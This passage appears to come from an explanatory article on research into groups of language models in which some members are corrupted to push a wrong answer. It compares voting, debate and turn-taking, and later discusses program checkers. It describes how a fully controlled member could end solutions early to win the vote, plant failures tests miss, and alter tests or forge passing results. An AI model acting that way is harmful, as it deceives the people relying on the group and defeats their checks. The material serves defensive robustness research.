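The paper's theory compares the strength of the two sides' contributions. Let R be the smallest expected reduction in error from an honest turn, and D the largest expected increase from a corrupted turn. Over a full round, the expected error falls if the corrupted share of the members is below

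R / (R + D).

If the good an honest turn does (R) is at least three times the harm a corrupted turn can do (D), the group can tolerate up to 75% corrupted members. With three corrupted members out of five, 2R has to exceed 3D.

To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers gave 32 multiple-choice questions to a group of five Llama-3.3-70B members, three of them corrupted. After each turn, they measured how strongly an uncorrupted copy of the model would favour the correct answer over the adversary's. In complete rounds, an honest turn raised the log-odds by 0.35 on average and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.05. The net gain of 0.56 per round multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.75, although only 57% of rounds had a gain. Because R and D are worst cases, these averages do not establish that the guarantee applies. The corrupted members also did little damage,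 with an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### A hint and an order

The main experiments used five open models and six sets of problems in maths, logic and object tracking. A corrupted member's prompt contained either a hint, which expressed confidence in a particular wrong answer, or an order to choose that answer. Members of the debate groups wrote complete answers, read one another's, revised their own and then voted. The table gives average accuracy, calculated from the published results.

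| Corrupted out of five | Vote, hint | Debate, hint | Taking turns, hint | Vote, order | Taking turns, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 86.1% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 74.2% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 41.7% | 57.4% | 8.0% | 16.7% |

With hints, taking turns does not lower accuracy on average when corrupted members are a minority, and it raises accuracy greatly when they are a majority. The largest gain was on a task of tracking seven objects, where Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 89.1% with three corrupted members. Debate helped the uncorrupted minority much less, although it uses up to twice as many output tokens. Having members take turns in the second round of debate raised its accuracy by an average of 14.8 points when most members were corrupted.

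Many of the corrupted members ignored the hint, which is why a vote with three of them was still right 46% of the time. The order is closer to real corruption. Under it, taking turns with two corrupted members was 10.8 points worse than voting on average, and 38.3 points worse in one case. With three, it was 29.3 points better. Across these two cases, voting is therefore the better choice if two corrupted members are more than about 2.7 times as likely as three.

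The ability of the corrupted models seems to matter in an unexpected way. With three corrupted 70-billion-parameter models and two honest 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy was 18.1% when the models voted and 86.1% when they took turns. Perhaps the large models tended to follow correct reasoning once it was written down. This result is based on 72 questions.

On one model, taking turns took only about 10% longer than voting when the server reused its earlier processing of the shared text. In groups of three with two corrupted members, average accuracy rose from 9.6% with turns of 10 tokens to 33.8% with turns of 150 or 300. Very short turns probably cut off an honest member before it could finish a useful step.

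### What a determined member could do

These corrupted members were all ordinary models with one extra line in their prompts, and they still tried to continue the solution sensibly. The paper leaves adaptive adversaries and open-ended tasks to future work.

The published algorithm does not prevent a member that an adversary fully controls from writing its preferred answer and ending the solution. If each of the five solutions starts with a different member, one corrupted member gets its first turn after 0, 100, 200, 300 or 400 tokens, depending on the solution. When honest members need more than 200 tokens to finish, the corrupted member can end at least three solutions with its own answer and win the final vote. Against this adversary, taking turns would protect the group far less than an ordinary vote, which one corrupted member out of five usually cannot swing. Requiring several members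 to approve the ending would turn the decision back into a vote.

Honest members also have to recover from bad text within their own reasoning. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested this on 15 open models by inserting misleading steps into their solutions, and concluded that optimising models for benchmarks does not account for this ability. A developer should therefore test it directly before relying on a model to correct a group. The task also matters, because a slanted summary or a bad recommendation may not give an honest member something definite to correct, as a wrong equation does.

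### Checking the answer itself

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without relying on the member who wrote it, by running code against tests or verifying each step of a formal proof. The group then returns any answer that passes, regardless of how many members support it.

One honest member is enough if the checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The corrupted members can submit as many wrong answers as they like, but they can only waste the checker's time, which the developer can limit by allowing one submission each. If honest members are right with probability p, independently of one another, a group with h of them succeeds with probability

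1 − (1 − p)^h.

If each honest member is right with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one of them is right is 80% with one honest member and 99.2% with three, regardless of how many members are corrupted. The 99.2% figure would be lower if the honest members' errors were correlated.

Most checks are less complete than this. The AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had all passed 200 tests, yet many still failed on rare inputs. A corrupted member could plant such a failure on purpose, in a case the tests do not cover. If its program and an honest one both pass, the group needs another rule for choosing between them, and the honest minority loses its advantage. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the stated theorem, so the developer has to fix the statement in advance. Otherwise, a corrupted member could prove something easier.

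The checker now decides the result, so an adversary will attack it instead of the voters. The checker has to run submitted code, and a hostile program could alter the tests or forge a passing result. The developer should therefore run each program in isolation and keep the expected results where the program can't access them.

A language model is a poor substitute for such a checker. In a code-writing test by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the judge had a reference solution and the test functions but did not run the code, and it often rewarded programs that did not work. The credibility-weighted group solved 12% or 16% of 50 problems, depending on which members could talk to each other, compared with 32% for a single member before any discussion.

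When checking a whole computation would take too long, the members can help check one another. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces this idea to work by Feige and colleagues on a weak verifier and several competing provers, at least one of which is honest. Later researchers turned the idea into practical protocols for handing computations to untrusted servers, and one of these protocols is in commercial use.

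In a common method, a referee steps in when two servers report different results. It asks both for their intermediate states and finds the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range. It then carries out that step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong. For a computation of a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds of questions. An honest server wins every dispute, however many dishonest servers it faces. The method requires every step to have a single correct result, so it can settle what a program outputs but not which of two essays is better.
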